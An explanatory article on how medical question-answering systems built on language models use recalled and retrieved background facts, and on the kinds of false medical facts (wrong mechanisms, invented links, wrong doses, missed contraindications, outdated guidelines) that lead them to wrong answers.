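# Unverified background knowledge in medical question answering by language models: how false facts lead to wrong answers

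## How a medical question-answering system gets the facts it reasons with

Medical question-answering systems are computer programs that answer questions from licensing exams, patients or doctors about disease, diagnosis and treatment. Most current systems rely on a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and writes answers by repeating that prediction. The model learns a great deal of medicine in training, but does not store it as a list of entries that someone could look up or correct. It produces true and false sentences by the same process, and they read equally well.

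Most clinical questions require more than one fact, so models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this series of intermediate reasoning steps a chain of thought. They found that showing a large model a few worked examples improved its results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, a primer for medical readers, recommends using the technique by default, most simply by adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the end of the prompt (the text given to the model). Each delimited part of the resulting text is called a reasoning step. A step may state several facts, and any statement that later steps take as given is a premise.

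### Where premises come from

Suppose a man with bladder cancer starts to hear ringing in his ear a week after his first chemotherapy. The cancer, the chemotherapy and the ringing are case facts, meaning that the question or the patient's record states them. The answer also depends on background knowledge, which holds for patients in general and is not stated in the question, such as which chemotherapy drugs damage hearing. The model can produce such a fact from its training without consulting a document (a recalled fact), or the system can get it from a document it has fetched (a retrieved fact).

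It is easy to mistake recalled facts for retrieved ones, because a model can write a document that looks like a source but contains only what the model recalls. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) describes systems in which the model first writes such background documents and then answers from them, and proposes MedRGAG, which combines this method with retrieval.

Most experiments on these systems use multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark them. Five sets come up again and again:

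- **MedQA**: questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, mostly long patient cases.
- **MedMCQA**: short questions from Indian medical entrance exams, across many subjects.
- **MMLU-Pro**: a hard general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question; medical studies use its health and biology parts.
- **JAMA Clinical Challenge**: 1,511 difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.
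- **MedXpertQA**: specialist-level medical questions with up to ten options.

The usual score is the share of right letters, which leaves open whether the background facts on the way to the letter were true.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Guidelines and drug approvals keep changing after a model's training ends. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents related to the question and gives them to the model to answer from.

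First someone chooses the documents, and a program splits them into passages. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a heart-disease system that uses 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents from 2012 to 2024. Its passages are at most 500 tokens long and overlap by 20%, so that text near a cut keeps some of its context. MedRAG, the toolkit that Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) present in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, can search about 54 million passages from 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Wikipedia and the clinical reference StatPearls. The choice of documents determines which facts a system can retrieve, and it can keep retrieving a guideline from 2012 until someone removes it from the collection.

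An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. The question gets a vector too. Ranking typically goes by cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*,

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Keyword methods still do well in medicine. The best known, BM25, scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight, and MedRAG can merge its ranking with those of vector methods. Designers also differ on what to search with. Xiong and colleagues use the question alone, since real patients do not arrive with answer options attached. The pipeline in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) searches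 with the options as well.

The top passages go into the prompt. MedRAG puts 32 of them before the question. The multilingual pipeline keeps five, and a language model first rewrites them to remove repetition and irrelevant material, so the answering model receives the rewritten text instead of the original passages. The answering model then writes its reasoning and answer as before.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is true or useful. The similarity score measures how close a passage's subject is to the question's. *Talk Before You Retrieve* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about controlling mosquito populations, for which the high-scoring passages dealt with climate and temperature. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts judged only 22% of the top 16 passages relevant. The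 model is also not confined to the passages it receives. It can fill a gap between two passages with a recalled fact, and the finished text need not show where it did so.

Xiong and colleagues found that a single search raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% on PubMedQA, whose questions are drawn from research abstracts that the collection contains. On MedQA, accuracy was 84.0% without retrieval and 82.8% with it. GPT-4 is an old model, but the difficulty comes from the questions. An exam case rarely names the thing one would have to look up. The reader must first work out the diagnosis or the drug, so a search using the question's own words comes too early.

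### The agent's loop

An agent is a system in which a model works in a loop, choosing at each turn to reason, search, use a tool or answer. The result of each turn is added to the agent's memory, usually a growing text, which the model reads before its next choice. The agent can therefore search again once it knows more. Some agents can also ask for more facts about the case. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, MEDIQ, that decides in each round whether to give a diagnosis or request more clinical evidence.

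*TC–RAG* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that a medical agent runs. Its actions are thought, tool observation, plan, backtrack, summary and conclusion. Each new thought or search result goes on top of a stack. Backtracking removes an item that the model has found to be wrong, and a summary condenses the accumulated items. The agent may stop only when it chooses "conclusion" and a number computed from the model's own uncertainty is below a set threshold. Jiang and colleagues added these controls because wrong facts accumulate in an agent's memory as the loop runs. But backtracking requires the model to notice the error, and the stopping rule depends on the model's own uncertainty, so a false fact that the model writes with confidence can get past both.

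### When to search

A system can search once before it starts reasoning, at every step, or only when something triggers a search. Each approach leaves recalled facts unchecked at different points in the reasoning.

Searching once before reasoning takes little compute, but the query comes from the question, so the model must rely on its training for any fact whose importance emerges only partway through. Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared search methods using the small model GPT-4o-mini on 862 questions that most models get wrong. Accuracy was 23.4% with no retrieval, 23.7% with a search before reasoning, and 26.3% when a separate prompt first criticised the model's draft and the search then targeted the gap. The gain is modest, and the comparison does not control for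 the additional model calls used by the better version.

In one case, a man loses feeling along the outer side of his forearm after heavy lifting, and the question asks which movement will be weak. The early search retrieved true facts about the radial nerve, which serves the muscles that extend the wrist, and the system answered wrist extension. The affected nerve was the musculocutaneous, which serves the muscles that bend the elbow. The search that followed the criticism found it.

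Searching at every step keeps the passages more relevant to the fact needed at that step. It also requires more searches, between four and nine per question in the main tests in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The model can still make claims in a step that its passages do not contain, because the system supplies the passages without checking the step against them.

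Some systems use a trigger to decide, as the model reasons, whether to search. The trigger may be the model's uncertainty, signs of error in its internal activity, or a learned habit. The medical models described in *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) learn when to search by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026), a study outside medicine, argues for deciding after each reasoning step instead of once per question or at every sentence. It also links 31% of failures to bad timing, with passages arriving while the model was still exploring strategies. When the trigger doesn't fire, the model completes the step without new evidence. Zhao and colleagues ran their trigger on 600 MedQA questions, and it never fired for 230 of them, so the model recalled all the background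 knowledge in those answers.

They also compared the options on public medical texts, with the average number of searches per question in brackets:

| When the system searches | JAMA cases, textbook passages (500 questions) | MedQA, StatPearls passages (600 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.4% | 61.7% |
| At every step | 45.4% (3.85) | 61.3% (5.57) |
| When their trigger fires | 47.6% (2.25) | 63.5% (0.96) |

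On the JAMA cases, any searching made the answers worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to textbooks that lacked the detailed facts the cases required, and to retrieved passages that were medically related but irrelevant. A trigger that chooses the right time to search can't help when the collection lacks the needed fact. On MedQA, using the trigger produced 11 more correct answers out of 600 than using no retrieval, a difference that could be due to chance. The main experiments show much larger gains, but in those GPT-5.1 wrote the "external" facts with access to the correct answers, and the team then screened the collection for facts that gave the answers away.

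### What "unverified" means

A background fact is unverified if it has not been checked against a source independent of the model's own output, such as a guideline, a drug label, a textbook or a clinician. Rechecking the fact with the same model, or taking a vote among several copies of that model, does not verify it, because the gap in training that produced a false fact is still there.

A system with a "verifier" may still rely on unverified knowledge. In the system by Dong and colleagues, a group of agents recalls the background knowledge a question needs, and a verifier judges whether their summary is consistent and sufficient before the search begins. This verifier is also a prompted language model, so the knowledge it approves remains unverified. Models may also fail to recognize when they need help. When Riccio and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini decide whether it needed another specialist,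 it requested one on 3 of 894 questions and answered 75.3% of the 894 incorrectly. Requesting a specialist is not quite the same as doubting a fact, but this result gives little reason to rely on a model's self-assessment.

Many of the facts a model recalls are true, even if they are unverified. To check a claim against a passage in the prompt, a person or program has to compare the two, because including the passage does not by itself verify the claim.

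### One question, worked through

*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a MedQA question about a 67-year-old man with ringing in his ear. He had chemotherapy before his main treatment, and a test shows hearing loss of the inner-ear or nerve type. In the question, a drug has caused his symptoms, and the task is to identify how that drug produces its *beneficial* effect. The options are blocking the proteasome (the cell's protein-disposal machinery), over-stabilising microtubules (part of the cell's skeleton), generating free radicals, and cross-linking DNA.

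Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 chose free radicals. These are linked to hearing loss, but the question was how the drug works against the cancer. With one search, the model wrote that it could not determine the answer because neither the question nor the passages named the drug.

The team's own system, i-MedRAG, works in rounds. In each round, the model writes a query, a retriever fetches passages, and the model writes a short answer from them. The system is a simple agent in which the model chooses what to search for, but the number of rounds is fixed in advance. To save space, later rounds include the earlier queries and answers but not the passages. Ordinary RAG picks the answer *A* that maximises P(*A* | *Q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), where *Q* is the question and the *d*s are passages. i-MedRAG picks the answer that maximises P(*A* | *Q*, (*q*₁, *a*₁), …, (*q*ₙ, *a*ₙ)), where each *q* is a query and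 each *a* is its answer, both written by the model.

The first query, about how the chemotherapy for this cancer works, turned up nothing. The second asked for side effects and got a list without hearing loss. The third asked which of these drugs can cause such hearing loss, and the answer was cisplatin. The fourth asked how cisplatin works, and the model settled on cross-linking DNA, which is correct. It needed these background facts:

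| Background fact | Where it came from | What checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors use cisplatin ahead of the main treatment for this cancer | Round 3, written by the model with passages in view | Nothing |
| Cisplatin can cause this kind of hearing loss | Round 3, the same answer | Nothing |
| Cisplatin cross-links DNA | Round 4, written by the model with passages in view | Nothing |
| The damage to DNA kills cells, which is the point of the treatment | The final analysis, probably recalled | Nothing |
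| The other three options are not how cisplatin treats cancer | Never written down; recalled if the model used it at all | Nothing |

The first three may well be retrieved facts. But the published example leaves out the retrieved passages, so readers cannot tell whether "cisplatin" appeared in them or came from the model. By the last step, the system has only the model's sentences.

All five facts are true, but the second round shows how a false one could have affected the answer. Its list of side effects included "systemic illness associated with granulomatous infections". This is a known complication of BCG, a live bacterial treatment that doctors put into the bladder, but it is not a typical effect of chemotherapy. The system added the item to the history with the same status as everything else, and it did no harm only because no later query relied on it.

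## Kinds of false medical fact

The facts behind the cisplatin answer were all true. The content of a false background fact largely determines which source could correct it and which part of the answer it affects. This section therefore classifies false facts by content rather than by how the errors arose. Other schemes exist, such as the five types of planted falsehood in the MedMisBench benchmark.

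### Wrong mechanism or direction of effect

A mechanism is the chain of events by which a drug or disease produces its effects. A false statement about a mechanism can give the wrong chain, or it can give the right chain but reverse the direction of an effect, such as by saying that a drug raises something it lowers.

GPT-3.5 made a mistake of this kind when it chose free radicals over DNA cross-linking in the cisplatin question. This would lose one mark in an exam but could do more harm in a clinic, because people reason from mechanisms to things they have not looked up. For example, a model that treated free radicals as the way cisplatin works might infer that any antioxidant must cancel the drug's effect.

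A system that misreads a text can get the direction of a drug's effect backwards. In *LABEL*, a study of what drug texts leave out, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found a sentence about treating high blood pressure in a text on norepinephrine, which doctors give to raise dangerously low blood pressure. The sentence was about alpha blockers, a different group of drugs. A system that took it to be about norepinephrine would conclude that norepinephrine lowers blood pressure, and could recommend it to a patient with high blood pressure.

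### Invented links

An invented link is a claim that one drug, gene, symptom or disease is connected to another when no evidence supports it. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built DrugAudit, a set of 3,772 questions drawn from drug databases, and used it to test several systems, including their own agent, DrugClaw. For example, one question asked what ChEMBL, a database of laboratory measurements on drugs, records for amiodarone against EGFR. Amiodarone is a heart-rhythm drug, and EGFR is a growth-signal receptor that several cancer drugs block.

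Biomni, a biomedical agent with access to databases, was asked for amiodarone's IC50 against EGFR in ChEMBL and answered 10.0 μM. (An IC50 is the concentration at which a substance halves some biological activity.) The correct answer is that ChEMBL has no such measurement. Biomni also supplied a plausible cell line and a record number that matches no record. Drugs that block EGFR often cause rashes, so the invented value could later lead the agent to blame amiodarone for a patient's rash.

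This one case does not show how often systems invent such values. Biomni scored 0.53 out of 1 on the 917 DrugAudit questions whose correct answer is "no data", but not all of the lost points came from invented values. Another system, ToolUniverse, declined 88% of all DrugAudit questions yet scored only 0.28 on these 917, so the AI judge must have marked many refusals as wrong.

Systems also deny links that exist. Prednisone Intensol, a brand of the steroid prednisone, is listed in the Orange Book, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) list of approved drugs. The agents Biomni and DeepEvidence, as well as GPT-5 without tools, all said it was not listed. A pharmacist who believed them might refuse to supply an approved product.

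A link that a model adds without support may still be true. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise conversations between doctors and patients. In one, a patient reported weight gain and infertility, and the doctor diagnosed acanthosis nigricans, a darkening and thickening of the skin. The small model Qwen3-8B added that this condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder, "which may explain infertility". Nobody in the conversation had mentioned PCOS. An AI judge labelled the sentence unsupported, and Yan and colleagues warn that it could lead a clinician to order hormone tests.

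Acanthosis nigricans is linked to PCOS, since insulin resistance is common in both, so the general statement is sound background knowledge. But the conversation doesn't support the suggestion that PCOS explains *this* patient's infertility. Hormone tests may be a good idea, but the clinician should know that the suggestion came from the model and not from the consultation.

A second summary in the study links a symptom to a diagnosis in a way that is harder to defend. A patient with a cough was diagnosed with diabetes insipidus, a disorder in which the body loses too much water in the urine. The model wrote that the cough was probably a secondary symptom of the condition. The doctor never said so, and cough is not a usual feature of diabetes insipidus. A clinician who accepted the explanation might stop looking for a separate lung disease.

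### Wrong doses, thresholds and other values

Some false medical facts are about the right subject but give the wrong number. Dose errors can have the most direct effect, because the number goes straight into a prescription. People who take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis take it once a week, and a model that wrote "daily" would be recommending a potentially fatal overdose.

The wrong numbers that Wang and colleagues document are counts from FAERS, the FDA's database of suspected side effects:

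| Question | Correct count | Biomni | DeepEvidence | GPT-5 without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of nausea with atenolol, a blood-pressure drug | 7,618 | 0 | 5,016,555 | "I don't know" |
| Reports of suicide attempts with aripiprazole, an antipsychotic | 1,517 | "I don't know" | 3,505 | "I don't know" |

Biomni and DeepEvidence ran on the same underlying model, GPT-5-mini, and both had tools. For atenolol, neither put the drug's name into the form that the database requires. Biomni found no matches, and DeepEvidence read off the total for every drug in the database. A doctor looking for the cause of a patient's nausea would rule atenolol out on the first figure and might panic at the second. (Even the correct count is no measure of risk, since it depends on how many people take the drug and how many of them report.)

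On DrugAudit, GPT-5 without tools scored 0.34 on questions about exact values and 0.92 on questions that asked what a drug treats. It declined more than half of all DrugAudit questions, and a refusal scores zero when the database holds an answer, so the low score does not mean that it invented two thirds of the values.

### False and missing contraindications

A contraindication is a condition in which a patient should not take a drug. A patient can miss out on a useful drug because of a false contraindication, or receive a dangerous drug because a real contraindication was left out.

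PrimeKG, a large medical database that stores facts as links between drugs and diseases, lists Crohn disease as a contraindication for tretinoin, an acne treatment. Rayeed and colleagues found apparent support for this in the FDA label (the official prescribing document) for a gel that combines tretinoin with the antibiotic clindamycin, but the label's bowel warning comes from clindamycin. A system that attached this true finding to the wrong drug could advise someone with Crohn disease against a cream that contains only tretinoin.

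Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, has a contraindication that a reader could easily miss. People with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, should not take it because it can make the weakness worse. Suppose a model recommends ciprofloxacin to such a patient and correctly describes the infections it treats. The recommendation is dangerous even though every background fact in the answer is true. Checking those facts would not reveal the problem, because the answer omits the contraindication.

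The texts that models learn from also leave out medical facts. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2011 audit of the Wikipedia articles on five statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Kupferberg and Protus, who did the audit, found no incorrect statements, but the articles often left out contraindications and drug interactions.

### Superseded facts

A superseded fact was correct until new evidence or a new official decision replaced it. Until November 2017, the threshold for high blood pressure in American guidelines was 140/90 mmHg. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association then lowered it to 130/80. A model that used the old threshold would not classify an American with readings of 134/84 as having high blood pressure.

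When a medical rule changes, the old version stays in textbooks, articles and web pages, and it may appear more often than the new one in a model's training data. Reference works also take time to update. Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger (2014) found that more than a third of Wikipedia drug articles were not updated within a year of an FDA safety warning.

### Hard cases

Many medical statements are only partly true, most commonly because they simplify a mechanism. GPT-3.5's answer contained some truth, since cisplatin does produce free radicals. "Cisplatin cross-links DNA" is also a simplification, because it leaves out how the damage kills the cell. A reasonable test is whether the missing detail would change the answer to the question. For a question about how cisplatin treats cancer, "it cross-links DNA" passes this test, but "it generates free radicals" does not. Free radicals would be a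 good answer to a question about how cisplatin causes hearing loss.

Disputed associations are harder to judge because experts disagree. The drug texts in *LABEL* include the bare heading "Osteoporosis-related fractures" for omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid. Observational studies have found more fractures among long-term users of such drugs, but these people may have been frailer to begin with. COMPASS, a randomised trial with more than 17,000 participants, found no significant increase in fractures with the related drug pantoprazole. It is therefore too strong to say either that omeprazole causes fractures or that it has no connection with them. The accurate claim is that some studies report an association but the cause remains uncertain, and a model that omits the uncertainty makes the claim false.

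Guidelines can also differ between countries. The European Society of Cardiology still diagnoses high blood pressure from 140/90 mmHg, so a sentence giving that threshold is out of date in the United States but correct in Germany. Anyone marking it true or false needs to know the place and the date.

Differences in the level of detail also cause problems, especially for automatic scoring. PrimeKG lists *adult-onset* myasthenia gravis as a contraindication for ciprofloxacin. When Rayeed and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to pick the condition from a list of close relatives, it chose myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia. This was scored as wrong, although a doctor would avoid ciprofloxacin in both conditions.

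### Why recall fails for rare diseases and new drugs

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that language models answer factual questions more accurately when their training data contains more relevant documents. Models therefore recall facts about rare diseases less reliably, because few people write about these diseases.

Evidence from medicine is less direct. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities. The models did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, paediatric surgery or allergy. The team attributes the difference to how much training text each field has, but did not measure the amount of text. A small specialty is also not the same as a rare disease, and some fields may have harder cases.

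A model may have seen no text about a drug approved after its training ended. It can still write a fluent paragraph about the drug by analogy with others that have a similar name or belong to the same class. *LiveMedBench* separates cases posted after each model's training cutoff, though it does not isolate new drugs. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on these later cases than on the full set, by at most four percentage points. Part of the drop may come from inflated scores on older cases, which the models could have seen in training.

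A second test gives better evidence that knowledge was missing. On cases from January 2026, GLM-4.5 scored 16.2% from memory and 20.5% with retrieval, compared with 22.5% on the full set. GPT-5.2 gained much less, rising from 36.8% to 37.2%. Retrieved information can also be out of date. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DrugClaw's databases may not yet include recently approved drugs and that they cover uncommon ones poorly.

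### Why models know benefits better than limits

A model may know what a drug treats but not who should avoid it, even when the drug is familiar. *LABEL*, published in November 2026, tests whether this gap results from what people write about drugs.

Rayeed and colleagues took 574 drugs from PrimeKG and drew three indications (conditions that the drug treats) and three contraindications for each, giving 1,722 facts of each kind. A program then searched each drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 PubMed abstracts for the disease's name or alternative names. Half of the PubMed search was for papers on treatment and half for papers on harm. The program also searched the FDA labels of the 472 drugs that had one.

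Famous drugs have longer articles, so the team compared each drug with itself. For drug *d*, let *a* be the number of indications that the text mentions and *b* the number that it omits, and let *c* and *e* be the same two numbers for contraindications. Because every drug contributes three facts of each kind, the pooled odds ratio simplifies to

OR = Σ *a*_d *e*_d / Σ *b*_d *c*_d

where the sums run over all drugs. A value of 1 means that the texts cover benefits and limits equally, and a higher value means that they favour benefits.

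| Text searched | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The gap remained when a language model, whose judgements closely matched those of four human annotators, counted only sentences that stated the relationship. It did not appear in Wikipedia's overall coverage of two kinds of *benefit* from another database, which suggests that the search program did not create it. But it almost vanished for drugs with 13 or more listed facts of the relevant kind. "Contraindication" is also a loose term here, since only about a tenth of the matching sentences that the annotators read were formal prohibitions, and most of the rest were warnings.

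A retrieval system that used only the "Contraindications" section of the FDA label would miss most of the listed conditions. That section mentioned just 2.6% of them, because most of the safety information is in warnings elsewhere in the label. For example, the label for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine warns of angle-closure glaucoma, an eye emergency that neither Wikipedia nor the PubMed abstracts mentioned in connection with the drug.

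The team then gave five versions of the model Qwen2.5 multiple-choice questions about such facts, without documents, where guessing would score 20%. From the smallest version (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on indications, but only from 22.2% to 27.2% on contraindications. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters also did better on indications (56% to 59%) than on contraindications (13% to 33%) when given harder questions, which used related diseases as the wrong options and allowed the models to decline. The myasthenia example suggests that some of these "wrong" answers were medically defensible, but two of the three models missed more than half of the contraindication questions by declining to answer.

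When the prompt included a passage that mentioned the right condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications, so the models could evidently use safety information once they had it. But missing text does not explain all the errors. Even among facts that Wikipedia mentions, the largest Qwen model got 84.2% of indications right and only 40.0% of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that this is because articles state a drug's uses at the start and bury its warnings in long lists. They did not have the models' training data, so they could show only a correlation between the texts and the errors.

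The models in the study are small and date from 2024. A larger model, GPT-5, may have a similar weakness. In DrugAudit, GPT-5 without tools did very well on questions about what drugs treat but scored zero on 127 questions about safety information shared by several databases. The comparison is only suggestive, because those questions have a different format and refusals count as failures.

Giving the model the FDA label for safety questions clearly improves accuracy only when the label contains the answer. On the 135 contraindication questions where the label mentioned the condition, replacing the Wikipedia and PubMed passage with one from the label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the other 211, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Over all 346 questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 6.6).

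## Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, or because it draws the wrong conclusion from facts that are true. These failures need different remedies, since retrieval can supply a missing fact but does little for a model that misuses the facts it already has.

*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* describes a case of missing knowledge. In one question, a man has psoriasis-like patches on his trunk, palms and soles, inflamed joints, red eyes and erosions on the penis, 20 days after risky sex. The right answer is Reiter's syndrome, a joint inflammation that follows an infection elsewhere in the body. The model, a version of Qwen3-8B, wrote that Reiter's syndrome does not typically cause such patches or erosions, ruled it out and chose secondary syphilis. The doctor who reviewed the answer pointed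 out that both are classic signs of Reiter's syndrome. Rejecting the diagnosis was reasonable given the false premise, and the same reasoning with the correct fact would probably have led to the right answer.

Another case from the same study is harder to classify. A man fell two metres onto his feet and has tingling in his thigh and strange sensations in both feet. The model wrote that he might have a spinal injury, then chose to sit him up on the stretcher to examine his neck. Sitting him up can make such an injury worse. The model may have lacked this knowledge or failed to apply it, and its written reasoning would look the same in either case.

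One way to find out is to add the rule to the question and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it probably lacked the fact or failed to recall it. If it still sits the man up, the fault lies in the inference. For a whole set of questions, let *A*₀ be the accuracy when the model has to recall the facts and *A*₁ the accuracy when the prompt supplies them. The share of errors that disappear is then

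(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

### An experiment with drug mechanisms

In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) ran this test on 6,000 questions. They started from DrugMechDB, a hand-built database of how drugs act on diseases, which covers 4,664 drug–disease pairs. Each mechanism is a directed graph, with arrows leading from the drug through proteins and processes to the disease. Each arrow has a label such as "increases abundance of" or "negatively regulates", so a reader can work out whether the drug should help by combining the effects along each path. For example, a drug that blocks a protein that raises blood pressure should lower blood pressure.

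A model could answer questions about real mechanisms from memory alone. Mohan and Karaletsos therefore changed one link in each mechanism and presented the change as something doctors had observed in patients taking an experimental drug. They made three kinds of change:

- **Added links** join the mechanism of one drug to that of a disease it does not normally treat. In one example, a new arrow from a protein that acamprosate acts on makes this drug for alcohol dependence a treatment for high blood pressure.
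- **Deleted links** break the only connection between a drug and its disease, so the drug should stop working.
- **Inverted links** reverse the direction of an effect, so the drug should fail or make the disease worse.

Half of the questions were controls. In the controls for added links, the new link had the opposite effect, so the chain was complete but the drug would not help. In the others, the change involved a random protein that plays no part in the mechanism, so the treatment's effect should not change.

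The position of the changed link also varied. A surface link starts at the drug named in the question. A deep link starts at a protein or process further along the chain, and the model has to work out how the drug connects to it.

For added links, the model had to write out the new mechanism or state that there was none. For the other changes, it chose one of four answers: the drug still works, it is partially blocked, it is fully blocked, or it is contraindicated because it could worsen the disease. Each question had an "open world" version, in which the model had to recall the normal mechanism, and a "closed world" version, in which the prompt included it.

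| Model | Facts recalled (open world) | Facts supplied (closed world) | Share of errors that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.86 | 65% |
| o3-mini | 0.63 | 0.92 | 78% |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 83% |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.97 | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.94 | 74% |

The last column is calculated with the formula above. o4-mini got 24% of the questions wrong with recalled facts and 3% wrong with supplied facts, so supplying the facts removed 21 of the 24 percentage points of error, or 88%. This suggests that o4-mini could reason about drug mechanisms quite well and failed mainly because it lacked the facts.

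Most of o4-mini's errors were on deep links. When a deep link was deleted, its accuracy was 0.23 with recalled facts and 0.93 with supplied ones. This makes sense because a model can't interpret a change in the middle of a chain without knowing the rest of the chain. On the control questions, Mohan and Karaletsos often found that a model had wrongly recalled the random protein as part of the drug's mechanism. The supplied graph corrected this error.

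GPT-4o had more trouble with the reasoning. Even with the mechanisms in the prompt, its accuracy was 0.96 on surface links but only 0.75 on deep ones. On the deep controls for added links, supplying the facts lowered its accuracy from 0.44 to 0.22. Given a complete chain from drug to disease, it often answered that the drug was a treatment, even though the chain pointed the wrong way. The percentages in the table are therefore net figures, since new errors offset some of the corrections.

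### What the supplied facts changed

Missing knowledge may explain fewer than 21 of o4-mini's 24 points of error, partly because DrugMechDB is incomplete. On questions where a deep link was deleted or inverted, the most common open-world answer was "partially blocked", which made up 55% of responses and always counted as wrong. In one case, the model's response described other pathways by which the drug could reach the disease. A web search confirmed these pathways, which were missing from DrugMechDB. The closed-world prompt specified which mechanism the question was about, so the model's answer then matched the answer key.

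Other "partially blocked" answers were plainly wrong. Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic that kills bacteria by blocking penicillin-binding proteins, which they need to build their cell walls. One question contained the false statement that ceftriaxone *increases* the activity of such a protein, PBP2. If that were true, the drug should fail or do harm, but o4-mini suggested that a higher concentration might be needed for the same inhibition. A higher concentration would instead raise the protein's activity further.

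Counting every "partially blocked" answer to a deleted or inverted link as correct would reduce o4-mini's open-world error from 24 points to about 14, according to a rough estimate from the published figures. Mohan and Karaletsos argue that the true accuracy lies between the strict and lenient figures. Even with lenient scoring, supplying the facts would remove more than three quarters of the errors, so the main finding still holds.

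A more awkward problem for the test is that an error can disappear when the facts are supplied even though no fact was missing. In the ceftriaxone answer, the model evidently had the relevant background fact, since it wrote about inhibition. Its reasoning failed because it kept using that fact after the question had replaced it. Yet on questions with inverted surface links, like this one, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.99 when the prompt included the normal mechanism, apparently because having the normal link next to the reversed one helped the model detect the reversal.

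A model may also know a mechanism but fail to recall it when needed. When asked directly, GPT-4o produced a mechanism for 85% of 1,000 known drug–disease pairs. Only 37% of its intermediate steps matched the database's, partly because the same mechanism can be described in several ways, but 90% of the links that could be compared had a consistent direction. It did much worse when it had to recall the mechanism unprompted and reason about a change to it. Supplying the facts fixes both missing knowledge and failed recall, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

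The closed-world results are also a best case for retrieval, because the prompt contained exactly the right mechanism as a short, clear graph, which an ordinary search won't reliably return. The five models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models probably recall more, which would reduce the open-world error, but the study does not show which kind of error would then be more common.

### Models that know a rule and do not apply it

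Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They gave six models short descriptions of patients or trial results, each followed by a statement, and asked whether the statement follows from the description (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or is left open by it (neutral). Each item also had two knowledge probes, which were sentences about the same case that the model had to judge true or false. One probe stated the relevant medical rule and applied it correctly, and the other got it wrong, so a model could not score well by agreeing with everything.

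The models averaged 0.918 on the probes and 0.25 on the main items. They also gave the same answer to an item 87% of the time across repeated runs, so the errors were not random slips. The results for o3, when it wrote out its reasoning, show how wide the gap could be:

| What the item requires | Main items | Knowledge probes |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an observed result from a proven effect | 0.72 | 1.00 |
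| Judging drug, dose and patient together | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Doubting a diagnosis that the findings do not support | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Weighing how serious a harm is against how common it is | 0.00 | 0.86 |

In one item, a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The statement to be judged is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The expected answer is "contradiction", because metformin is contraindicated when the kidneys work this poorly. It can build up and cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. When a probe stated this contraindication, the model agreed. But one response to the main item never mentioned her kidney function, and answered "neutral" on the grounds that metformin is not known to protect the kidneys.

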